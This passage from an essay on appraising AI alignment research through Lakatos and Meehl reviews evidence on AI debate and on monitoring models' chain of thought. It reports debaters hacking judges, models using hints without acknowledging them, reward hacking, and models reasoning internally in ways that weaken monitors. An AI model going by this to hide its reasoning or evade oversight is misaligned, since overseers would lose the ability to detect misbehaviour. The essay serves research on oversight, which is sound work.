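of the gap. This confirms half of what the team had hoped for in 2024. The debater became better at the task, but the judge kept its accuracy rather than improving.

The result depended on limiting the length of Bob's criticisms. In early runs they grew longer until he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. The researchers then limited criticisms to 150 words. Khan and colleagues had found the same bias in AI judges in 2024 and also used word limits, so the repair was not arbitrary. But Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to hack the judge unless researchers restrict them somehow, and that a word limit also keeps Bob from explaining himself fully. They also trained the debaters with a learning rate four times lower, so a critic would want to see how quickly hacking appears without Bob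 at the same learning rate.

They describe two other studies from 2026 that were less encouraging. Wells and colleagues also trained debaters on mathematics. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Gould and colleagues imitated training by selecting the best of several attempts. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic improved it little further.

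The training experiment also revived the idea that debate needs more turns. After the failures of 2022 and 2024, its defenders had said that extra turns might still matter in training. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues found that a weaker judge made hacking start sooner, and that letting Alice answer Bob's criticism offset this. This is only one result, but the prediction came two years before it.

### Which replies earned credit?

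| Reply | When it appeared | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Debate needs more turns | April 2022, before the test | Failed in 2022 and 2024, then helped in one training experiment in 2026 |
| Judges need to ask questions | 2023, with the result | No benefit for people or AI judges in 2024 |
| The judge must not see the text | 2023, with the result | Confirmed on reading tasks, as critics would expect |
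| The debaters were too weak | 2023, before the published test | Confirmed on reading tasks, with little effect elsewhere |
| Some judges are too weak | 2024, with the result | Supported in 2026, without an agreed minimum |
| Debaters need training | 2024, before the test | Partly confirmed in 2026, with word limits |

The defence as a whole was progressive in Lakatos's sense. It made at least two predictions that critics had no reason to share, one about persuasive debaters and one about training, and both were at least partly right. Debate's proponents also published most of the failures.

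But the claim that defenders of debate can now support is narrower than the one they started with. The evidence supports the claim that a critic who knows more than the judge often helps the judge, provided the judge can check the criticism. There is much less evidence that a long exchange between equals reveals the truth, although the theory of debate gets most of its power from such exchanges.

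Critics and defenders of debate can both make a fair case without ignoring any of the results. Critics can point out that the large gains came from hiding a text from the judge, that AI judges still sometimes do worse after a debate, and that the best training result needed a rule to stop debaters from winning by writing more. Defenders can answer that debate has now helped people in two experiments outside reading tasks, and that it slowed reward hacking in the first serious test of its original purpose.

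Defenders and critics of debate disagree mostly about what will happen when debaters are much stronger than the judge. So far the gap in ability has been small. In the 2026 training experiment, the judge could solve about 67% of the problems alone, and the trained model peaked at about 75%. Researchers could keep that judge and the word limit fixed, train increasingly strong debaters on harder problems, and give the version without a critic the same learning rate. They could also include debaters that another team had trained to hide mistakes. If the judge's verdicts stayed reliable when the debaters could solve, say, three times as many problems as the judge, critics of debate would have to take it much more seriously. If the verdicts became unreliable under every reasonable limit on what debaters may write, defenders could no longer blame weak debaters or a lack of training.

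## Did the defence of reading models' written reasoning hold up as models improved?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers check it, usually with the help of another AI model, for signs of cheating or harmful plans. This works best if the chain of thought is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer. Experiments since 2023 have found that it often isn't. Defenders of the practice reply, as defenders of debate did, that the experiments used the wrong kind of task. But if they are right, reading the chain of thought should become less useful as models improve.

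### Hints that models used without mentioning

*The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes the best-known early experiment, in which Turpin and colleagues (2023) built sets of similar prompts that differed in some biasing feature. The feature changed the model's answer, but the written reasoning didn't mention it.

Those models had no special training in reasoning. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write at length before answering, and *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that they mention such cues significantly more often than other models do. Anthropic researchers tested how far this improvement went in a study that same year, which Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes and partly repeats. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint might be an expert's supposed opinion, or an answer key left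 in the question's formatting. If the model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint:

$$\text{faithfulness rate}=\frac{\text{switches that acknowledge the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

When models used a hint to reach an answer, their written reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. With further training that rewarded correct answers, the rate rose only modestly and then levelled off. Models trained to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

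Young ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young's hints were more explicit, the grading was more generous, and the company hosting the model may have updated it in the meantime. We can't tell how much each of these mattered, but grading alone can make a large difference, since one method gave an average of 69.7% over all the models and another gave 82.6% for the same answers.

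How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They acknowledged a hint about their own supposed earlier answer in 35.5% of cases, and a hint presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key in 79.4%. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found omissions in models' written reasoning on ordinary prompts too, without planted hints.

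### The reply from necessity

These hints all give the answer away, so a model can use one without working anything out. A model solving a hard problem may have no such shortcut. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a general argument for reading models' written reasoning. The paper has more than forty authors, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere.

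They start from how a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, processes text. Information passes upwards through its layers, and the only way for a result from a high layer to get back to a low one is for the model to write something down and read it again. If a model has $L$ layers and writes $T$ tokens before answering, the longest chain of steps it can carry out, one after another, is roughly

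$$L \text{ without writing}, \qquad (T+1)\,L \text{ with writing}$$

A model with 80 layers can perform 80 steps in sequence when it produces one token, and about 40,000 when it writes 500 tokens. Korbak and colleagues conclude that for a long enough calculation, "Transformers must use chain of thought as a form of working memory".

This part of the argument is close to a theorem, but it doesn't guarantee that people can understand what a model writes, since a model could in principle give words private meanings. Korbak and colleagues add that people can understand the text by default, because models learn to write from human language. They also distinguish a model's need to reason in writing from its propensity to do so when it doesn't need to. Propensity must explain the differences that Young found, because models could use all of those hints without writing out any steps.

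The reply leads to a new prediction, that a model will nearly always reveal a difficult clue because it has to work through the clue in writing. Someone who concluded from the Anthropic study that written reasoning is mostly for show would expect the model to leave out difficult clues about as often as easy ones.

The defence could still become an empty excuse. Whenever a text was uninformative, a defender could say that the model hadn't needed to write anything. To prevent this, researchers have to test separately whether the model needs to write, for instance by making it answer immediately. If it fails without writing and succeeds with writing, but a reader can't find the clue in the text, that counts against the defence.

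Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, defend written reasoning differently. They argue that reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since no short explanation can include everything that influenced an answer. They reproduced the negative result with three small models, which left the hint out in at least 80% of cases. Then they sampled 128 answers to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of several answers would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's supposed opinion, that chance reached nearly 90% with 16 answers for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. When the hint was in the formatting, extra answers made little difference.

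This is weak support for reading the text as a safeguard. If a model mentions a hint in only 13% of its answers, the chance of at least one mention in 16 is

$$1-0.87^{16}\approx 0.89$$

but someone monitoring the model usually has only the one text it wrote. Nor does saving space seem to be the whole explanation, because in the Anthropic study the texts that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it. Zaman and Srivastava have a better case on a narrower point. Replacing the whole text with three dots often changed the answer, so the text could matter even when it didn't mention the hint.

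### Tests with harder tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a more direct test of the reply from necessity in August 2025. It gave models questions they couldn't feasibly answer without a clue, and studied whether an automated monitor could detect when they had used one. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), if a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough information for the monitor to tell.

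The reply predicted this outcome, and the Anthropic result alone gave little reason to expect it. But the test came out less than a month after the paper by Korbak and colleagues, and METR's Elizabeth Barnes was one of that paper's authors. The dates therefore don't show that anyone made the prediction before seeing the data. Using a clue to answer a question is also much less serious than the acts people worry about most.

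Jia and Mu (2026) ran a separate test a year later in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took questions that a small model had answered correctly, put a mistake into one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. If the model still reached the right answer, the altered step hadn't determined it. Gemma 2 9B followed the mistake to a wrong answer more often on the benchmarks that were harder for it.

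| Benchmark | Accuracy before the change | Followed the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning (BBH) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The mathematics questions had altered numbers or operations and the other questions had misleading sentences, so Jia and Mu also tried each kind of mistake on the other kind of task. Misleading sentences led the model astray only 6.5% of the time in school mathematics, while altered numbers did so 64.5% of the time in a harder arithmetic task. Misleading sentences led it astray less than 25% of the time on the harder arithmetic, so the kind of mistake still mattered there. But both kinds did more damage on that task than in school mathematics, as the reply would predict.

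In some of these results, the model may simply have followed a confident false statement because it hadn't learned the answer. Among the general knowledge subjects, it followed the mistake 7.5% of the time in high-school psychology and 53.7% in "global facts". Recalling a fact takes few steps, so the model probably didn't need to write anything. The arithmetic results are better evidence for the reply, because arithmetic requires a chain of steps.

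All three models in the study were small. The pattern was similar in a Llama model but much weaker in a reasoning model, which followed mistakes less often in general. The reasoning model may have relied less on its text or been better at checking it. Jia and Mu also note that they tested whether the text influences the answer, not whether it describes what goes on inside the model.

*Reasoning Theater* (2026) used probes to predict two models' final answers from their activations. On general knowledge questions, the probes could often predict the answer from the beginning of the reasoning, well before a reader of the text could. On graduate-level science questions, the probes were much less accurate at first and improved as the model wrote, which suggests that the model was still working out the answer.

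*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) found the opposite trend: unfaithful reasoning became more common as problems got harder. A defender can answer that a hard problem doesn't always require written reasoning, since an obscure biology question may be hard only because the model doesn't know a fact. The benchmark gives this some support, because models reasoned more faithfully on mathematics and logic than on factual questions. But this answer comes after the result, so it needs its own test. Researchers could sort problems by how much written reasoning improves a model's accuracy, then check whether unfaithfulness falls as that improvement grows.

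### What the reply implied about better models

If models reveal their reasoning because they need to write it out, they have less need to reveal it once they can do more of it internally. In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues expected that "fewer tasks will satisfy the externalised reasoning property" as models became capable of more complex reasoning in their activations.

An early sign of this came in 2023, when Tamera Lanham and colleagues measured how often a model's answer depended on its written reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) reports that faithfulness by this measure rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then fell. It points out that all of these models came from one family.

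By 2026 researchers were measuring unwritten reasoning directly, by the time a person would need for the hardest tasks a model can do without writing. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that this time doubles about half as fast as the corresponding time for software tasks on which models may write, which doubles every 182 days. If both trends continue for $t$ days, and we ignore the difference between the tasks, the ratio between the two times grows by a factor of

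$$\frac{2^{t/182}}{2^{t/364}}=2^{t/364}$$

So the gap between what models can do with and without writing would double about once a year, and the hardest tasks a model can do would still need writing. But any given task would eventually stop needing it. If models can do five-minute tasks without writing today, they would be able to do 80-minute tasks without it after four doublings, or about four years.

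It may happen sooner. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes tests on mathematics problems by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model tested managed problems of about six minutes. The increase is 2.7 doublings, or nearly three years of progress at the rate Redwood Research found, though the two groups used different problems.

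Part of the explanation is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a huge amount of text before developers train it to be useful. A common measure of how well it predicts is perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens, to which the model gave probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_N$ as it went along, this is

$$\exp\left(-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right)$$

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining can do more without writing, and that some architectural changes also increase this ability. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. They expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought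 monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity, and mentions a press report that GPT-6 Astra passes information through its layers repeatedly. If so, the simple form of the limit of $L$ steps without writing no longer applies to that model.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than the UK AI Security Institute had expected.

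### A better theory of a less useful practice

The reply has made both kinds of progress that Lakatos asked for, since it predicted something new and tests partly confirmed the prediction. Meanwhile, the practice it defends, reading models' written reasoning, is becoming less useful. The reply claims only that if a task needs written working, the text will be informative. Better models need written working for fewer tasks, so the claim applies less often, but that doesn't make it false.

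Suppose that a fraction $n$ of the harmful tasks a model might attempt need written working. A monitor catches the model with probability $d$ on those tasks and $q$ on the rest. Overall, it catches

$$nd+(1-n)q$$

of them. Take $d=0.95$ and $q=0.3$, which are invented figures. When $n$ is 0.9, the monitor catches about 89% of the harmful tasks, and when $n$ falls to 0.2 it catches 43%. The reply is a claim about $d$, which has not changed. Anyone who depends on the monitor also needs to know $n$, and Korbak and colleagues left open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning at all.

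The whole decline can't be counted as a success for the reply, because critics who never trusted written reasoning could also have predicted that it would become less informative. The reply implies that the decline should be concentrated in tasks that models have learned to do without writing. If written reasoning became equally uninformative on tasks that models still can't do without writing, the reply would be wrong. Wang and colleagues' study doesn't settle this, because it examined the ability to reason without writing, which they call an imperfect proxy for how hard a model is to monitor. OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-6 Astra doesn't settle it either. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the report as saying that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did, but this describes an overall decline, which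 both sides expected.

Some researchers are trying to increase $q$ instead. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes extra training that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its output. In tests, this made written reasoning easier to monitor in models where it had become less informative, and helped monitors predict unsafe responses in models where it hadn't. If this works on the strongest models, written reasoning could stay useful for tasks that don't require it, but training would have to keep it informative. That would help the practice of reading models' reasoning, but it wouldn't be evidence for the reply from necessity.

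### When the subject keeps changing

Because developers keep replacing the models that alignment researchers study, a correct finding can be out of date within a year. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25% of the hints that changed its answer in one test, but that result is weak evidence about a model released in 2026.

The tests also lose power as models change. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, which says that this model uses clues in the prompt much less than earlier ones did, "making our existing assessments less informative". The faithfulness rate counts only the answers that a hint changed, so if hints change 10 answers out of 500, a rate of 30% means three faithful texts out of 10. As its title indicates, the post disputes that such tests have stopped working, but a test can become less useful without anyone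 having made a mistake.

This makes it harder to judge which side of a dispute was right. When a defended method stops working, the defence may have been wrong from the start, or it may have been right about models that nobody uses any more. Similarly, an antibiotic can stop working because bacteria have become resistant, even if biologists were right about how it killed them. To tell the two cases apart in alignment, researchers need to rerun old tests on old models. They can do this if someone has kept the weights, but not if a company has changed or withdrawn the model. This may be why nobody can fully explain DeepSeek-R1's two different scores.

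Each new model also provides fresh evidence for testing a rebuttal, because nobody can fit a claim to the behaviour of a model that doesn't exist yet. More than a year before GPT-6 Astra came out, Korbak and colleagues predicted that fewer tasks would need written working.

To use this advantage, proponents have to state their claims in terms they can measure in any model. "AI models' written reasoning is informative" may be true one year and false the next. A longer-lasting claim would be that when writing out its reasoning raises a model's success rate on a task from below 10% to above 90%, a monitor can find the crucial step in at least 95% of the texts. Researchers could check this on every new model and record how many of the tasks they worry about still show that rise in success.

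## What could a reviewer ask of a rebuttal?

Proponents rarely commit to a claim that others can check on every new model unless somebody asks them to. Reviewers are well placed to ask, because they see a rebuttal before publication and can recommend rejecting it. The psychologist Paul Meehl worked out much of what reviewers would need in *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990).

### Money in the bank

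Meehl agreed with Lakatos that scientists may protect a theory's hard core when a prediction fails. He thought this was worthwhile only if the theory already had an impressive record, which he called "money in the bank", and showed no clear signs of degeneration. A theory builds such a record by predicting things that would be a "damn strange coincidence" if it were false. A theory of the weather that predicts rain some time next April deserves no credit. One that correctly names the five days on which it will rain deserves more attention, and one that also gives the correct amount for each day deserves a great deal. Meehl also gave credit for near misses if the prediction was precise enough.

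He offered only "friendly advice" about which assumption to blame, but he did sort the assumptions into kinds. If $T$ is the theory, a test of it has the form

$$(T\land A_t\land A_i\land C_p\land C_n)\rightarrow(O_1\rightarrow O_2)$$

In words, if the theory and all the assumptions are true, anyone who observes $O_1$ will also observe $O_2$. $A_t$ stands for the other theories the prediction relies on, $A_i$ for assumptions about the instruments, $C_p$ for the assumption that nothing else interferes, and $C_n$ for the claim that the researchers ran the experiment as they described it.

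The imaginary team's lie detector misses many lies in a new test. $A_t$ might be the assumption that models represent all lies in the same way, and $A_i$ the assumption that the detector reads the right activations. The team can check the detector directly if it blames $A_i$, but if it blames $A_t$, it also has to explain why the detector worked on the lies in the old test. Meehl warned against "gerrymandering", which is adding an assumption to explain one failure while ignoring what it implies everywhere else.

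Few alignment agendas have a strong record of successful predictions, so a reviewer who applied Meehl's rule strictly would let proponents defend hardly any of them. It seems fairer to ask more of the rebuttal when the agenda's record is thin. The reviewer could ask for a new risky prediction, which a proponent can make even without past successes.

### Scoring the risk

In *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (1967), Meehl pointed out that physicists usually predict a number, so better measurements make their theories harder to confirm, but psychologists usually predicted only that one group would score higher than another. With enough data, researchers will find some difference between almost any two groups, so a prediction from even a worthless theory has about an even chance of being right. Meehl's example was a personality questionnaire with 550 items. In a sample of thousands,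 men and women differed significantly on all but 43, although its designers had included fewer than a tenth of the items with masculinity or femininity in mind.

A rebuttal that predicts only that the repaired method will "improve" has the same weakness. Meehl's remedy was an index of corroboration, which Nalborczyk explains in *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science*. Let $S$ be the width of the range of results that people thought plausible beforehand (Meehl used the German word *Spielraum*). Let $w$ be the width of the range that the prediction allows, and $d$ the distance by which the result falls outside that range, or zero if it falls inside. Then

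$$C=\left(1-\frac{d}{S}\right)\left(1-\frac{w}{S}\right)$$

The first factor is the closeness of the result, and the second is the intolerance of the prediction.

Suppose the lie detector team says it has found and fixed a fault. The team could predict that the detector will now catch 8 to 12 percentage points more lies, or only that it will catch more. If nobody thought a change of more than 20 points in either direction was plausible, $S$ is 40. The first prediction allows a range of 4 points and the second a range of 20.

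| Change after the repair | "The gain will be 8 to 12 points" | "Performance will improve" |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| +7 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| +2 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| −5 | 0.61 | 0.44 |

The narrow prediction scores higher even when it just misses, as Meehl intended. But there is a serious problem in the last row, where the repair has made the detector worse and the narrow prediction still scores higher than the vague one does when it comes true. The index also depends on $S$. If the team had persuaded everyone that changes of up to 100 points were plausible, a gain of 2 points would score 0.95. The index also ignores what critics expected, so a precise prediction that everyone would have made can get full marks.

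A reviewer could therefore use the intolerance factor to compare how risky two predictions are, but should decide separately, before the test, what result would count as a success. Meehl also suggested averaging the index over a series of tests and reporting the average with the number of tests. The average would roughly summarize a theory's record, but it would have the same weaknesses as the index.

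Meehl (2003) was still urging psychologists to invent theories strong enough to predict a number or a narrow range, in *Causal and inferential relations between substantive theory, statistical hypothesis, and observational data*. Alignment researchers rarely have such theories. But someone who blames a bad result on a fault can often measure how much damage the fault does in another setting, then predict that fixing it will improve the result by about that much.

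### Reviewing the plan first

Some journals review a study before anyone knows the results. For a Registered Report, the authors submit their question and methods, and the journal decides at that stage whether to publish. If the authors follow their plan, the journal publishes the paper whatever they find.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The evidence supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the Registered Reports. They think a plausible reason is that Registered Reports reduce publication bias, false positives or both. The gap may not be entirely due to bias, since psychologists may choose the format for hypotheses they already doubt. But 96% is hard to believe as a success rate, because even if every hypothesis were true, studies with an 80% chance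 of detecting the effect would succeed only 80% of the time.

A rebuttal suits this format well because the proponent has already said what went wrong, and the next step is usually a single retest. A journal could review the plan for the retest, with advice from whoever reported the negative result, and publish the outcome either way.

### Designing the test with the critics

In an adversarial collaboration, people with opposing theories design an experiment together and agree in advance what each result would mean. A large recent example tested two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is central to that broadcast. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and the theory's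 proponents locate it mainly towards the back of the cortex.

*An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) described the plan two years before *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the results. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects and letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds while neutral researchers recorded their brain activity with one of three methods.

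| Question | Workspace theory predicted | Integrated information theory predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers read what a person sees? | In the prefrontal cortex too | Best at the back, with nothing gained by adding the prefrontal cortex | They could tell faces from objects in both areas, but could reliably tell which way a face was turned only at the back |
| What happens while an image stays in view? | Bursts in the prefrontal cortex when it appears and when it disappears | Activity at the back for as long as it stays | 25 of 657 electrodes at the back showed lasting activity; none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of bursts |
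| Which areas synchronise? | The prefrontal cortex and areas specialised for faces or objects, briefly | Areas at the back, for as long as the image stays | The registered measure supported neither theory |

After the registered measure of synchrony supported neither side, Ferrante and colleagues tried another. It showed the prefrontal link that workspace theory predicted, at the right time, while the link at the back of the brain was brief. This supports workspace theory somewhat, but less than the same result on the registered measure would have.

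Both sides kept their theories. Ferrante and colleagues had expected this to be possible, because the experiment tested where each theory locates consciousness in the brain, not the theory's mathematical or computational core. Proponents of integrated information theory counted the first two predictions as successes, although the plan had listed the first as not critical for their theory. They suggested that the third might have failed because there were only 12 electrodes in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex, and only a minority of the 12 showed lasting activity. They also complained that the analysis had relaxed a registered rule for choosing electrodes, but Ferrante and colleagues say that a stricter choice gave similar results.

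*Beyond Cortical Signatures* (Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige, 2026) reports that proponents of workspace theory have also published their own interpretation of the data. They would find it hard to blame the equipment for the missing second burst, because the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when images appeared, and other areas responded when the images disappeared.

The New York Times (2025) reported that the collaboration fell into the same sharp conflicts it was meant to avoid. But the collaboration did make the replies easier to judge, because the plan specified how much each prediction mattered, so nobody could claim afterwards that a failed one had never been central. The complaint about electrodes is also specific enough to test with denser recordings. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), who include leading proponents of both theories, have since published a plan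 to test them in monkeys and mice, *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

Supporters and critics of an alignment method could work in the same way, with a third team running the experiment. The two sides would first have to find a question on which they expect different answers. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige point out that even a well-run experiment can't separate theories that make the same prediction.

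### How far AI research has got

Machine learning researchers have tried some forms of preregistration. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) mentions a 2020 NeurIPS workshop that reviewed plans before any results existed, and a short template that Hofman and colleagues proposed in 2023 for registering studies of predictive models. But *Reproducibility* (2025) states that AI research venues do not require preregistration, and argues that they should.

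Others have proposed milder rules. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, suggests that conferences should at least ask authors whether they preregistered a study and, if not, why. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) want machine learning conferences to add a track for "refutations and critiques", to give researchers who find mistakes in earlier papers a respected place to report them. Alignment researchers often publish at the same conferences, or in forum posts and company reports that no reviewer has to approve, so advance commitments in alignment are mostly voluntary.

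In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI predicted the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4. They took conversations that users had had with an older model, let the new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. They registered their predictions publicly before the release and revised them after it, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

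Williams and colleagues first hypothesised that these forecasts would be better than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. The results did not support this (p = 0.66). Their second hypothesis was that the forecasts would be better than ones based on prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The forecasts from before the release gave this only weak support (p = 0.13) and the revised ones gave it strong support (p = 0.006), but they then found a mistake that had made the rival forecasts look worse than they were. Correcting it raised the p-value for the revised forecasts to 0.047, and they state that the result "should not be described as confirmatory". They had registered the original forecasts and published all three versions of the analysis, so readers can see how much the revision and the correction each changed the result.

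They also offer two explanations that work like rebuttals. They attribute the first failure partly to the many rates that had hardly changed, which made a forecast of "no change" hard to beat. Where a rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, their forecast was closer than "no change" in 8 of 11 cases. This explanation may be right, but nobody can know before a release which rates will change, so it needs a test on another model.

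The explanation for their largest error is stronger. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, and the actual rate was 35.2. They blamed differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how tools behaved. To check, they ran GPT-5.4 in the simulation on conversations from its own release, which left those differences as the main source of error. They estimate that with a perfect simulation their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The next step would be to improve the simulation and register a forecast for the next model.

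### A one-page form

A reviewer can ask for this kind of commitment without a new conference track, using five questions that fit on one page. In the invented example, the team's detector caught 70% of the lies in its original test but only 58% in the new one.

| Question | Badly filled in | Well filled in |
|---|---|---|
| Which assumption do you blame? | The detector was not set up properly for this test. | The detector reads only the last word of each reply. Replies in the new test end with a polite closing sentence, so it reads that instead of the lie. |
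| What evidence of the fault do you have, apart from the disputed result? | Everyone knows that detectors are sensitive to such things. | When we add closing sentences to the replies in our original test, the detector catches 60% of the lies instead of 70%. |
| What new result do you predict, how large, and by when? | Future versions will perform better. | If it reads the whole reply, the detector will catch 8 to 12 points more of the 4,000 lies in another laboratory's unpublished test, with no more false alarms. We will report the result by 1 March 2027. |
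| What are you still free to change? | We will use whichever settings work best. | Nothing. We have fixed the layer and the threshold, and we attach results for all six ways of reading the whole reply that we tried on our own data. |
| What result would end this defence? | We would need to investigate further. | A gain of less than 4 points. We would then withdraw this explanation and say that the detector misses lies of this kind. |

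The team in the middle column may be right that the setup was poor, but no result could show that the team was wrong. In the right-hand column, the prediction follows from the second answer. Closing sentences lowered the detector's score by 10 points in the original test, so removing their effect should recover about 10 points elsewhere. A gain between 4 and 8 points would mean the fault was real but smaller than the team thought.

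The reviewer should also check that the test is precise enough for so narrow a prediction. Suppose that reading the whole reply lets the detector catch an extra 14% of the lies but makes it lose 4% that it caught before. The gain is 10 points, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.14+0.04-0.10^2}{4000}}\approx0.0065$$

or about 0.65 points. With only 100 lies it would be about 4 points, and the result could easily fall outside the predicted range by chance.

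A reviewer should also ask the critics what gain they expect. If they too expect about 10 points, a gain of that size would add little support for the team's idea of how models represent lies.

Someone also has to return to the form when the date arrives. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules a model keeps during pretraining, is a good example. It lists every registered prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable. It also lists results that were named in advance as refuting a group of predictions. Seven of these applied, and two occurred. A prediction is unscoreable if a check on the instrument or the intervention failed. Reviewers should insist that the author describe those checks beforehand, because otherwise the author could call every failure unscoreable.

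### Objections to asking

**Cheap experiments make the form easy to evade.** An author can run the test in secret, see that it works and then present the result as a prediction. Vaccaro quotes a 2023 paper by Horton and colleagues, which says "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of preregistering experiments that cost a dollar and take 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make commitments more necessary, because researchers can search through many versions. To demonstrate this, Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether language models show anchoring, a bias towards a number they have just seen. The results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction.

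In Vaccaro's template, authors report how many prompts and models they tried in pilot tests and confirm that they have not started collecting data. These questions will catch carelessness better than dishonesty. It is safer to test the prediction on data the author can't have seen, such as results from another laboratory's unpublished test or from a model that nobody has trained yet.

The commitment should also be somewhere the author can't alter it. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) contains a precise prediction, 0.435 ± 0.03, but the researchers kept it in their own project records rather than an outside registry. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* had a program to enforce its registered plan, but the researchers later found no evidence that it had ever run. A public registry avoids both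 problems, and even a dated forum post is better than a private file.

**Exploratory work should not require the form.** Researchers often don't know why a method failed, and they will learn more by trying things than by filling in forms. *Reproducibility* cites evidence that preregistration can make projects longer and more stressful, although researchers who have used it generally recommend it. The form should therefore apply only when a proponent asks readers to discount a negative result. Someone who writes "we don't know why this failed, and here are three ideas" is not asking for that, so they don't need the form. For projects that may have to change course, Vaccaro suggests registering the rule for doing so, such as switching to harder questions if a pilot shows accuracy above 90%.

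**Critics' results need the same scrutiny.** A critic can try many settings and report the one in which a method fails, just as a defender can report the one in which it wins. A critic's test may also be too weak to find a real benefit. Suppose that a test gives a false positive 5% of the time. If it has only a 20% chance of detecting a real improvement, a negative result multiplies the odds that the improvement is real by

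$$\frac{0.80}{0.95}\approx0.84$$

which should hardly change anyone's mind. If the chance of detection is 95%, the factor is about 0.05. This is Mayo's demand for severe tests, applied to the people who report failures.

A reviewer can therefore give critics a similar page of questions. The reviewer should ask how large an improvement their test could have detected, how many other tests they tried, whether they gave the method the same tuning budget as the baseline, and what result they would have accepted as a success. If the critics can't answer, the proponent may fairly ask for a better test before explaining the failure.

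## When should a funder stop paying for a defended agenda?

A reviewer judges one rebuttal, but a funder has to decide whether the whole agenda deserves another grant, often before anyone knows how the rebuttal will turn out. In "History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions" (1971), Lakatos wrote that people could rationally stick to a degenerating programme, but mostly in private. He said journals should refuse papers that only restate the position or explain failures away by adjusting words, and "Research foundations, too, should refuse money."

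This is hard to reconcile with his claim that he was appraising programmes rather than giving advice. In a footnote he conceded that such refusals may be controversial, require common sense, and must be open to appeal. An appeal may even question the rule that the funder applied.

A few pages earlier, Lakatos warns that a programme lagging badly behind "may still stage a comeback". If every foundation follows his advice and stops funding such programmes, the comeback has to happen without money, which is close to what Feyerabend objected to. Research that needs thousands of hours on expensive chips can't continue without funding, though a philosopher could keep a degenerating programme going in a library.

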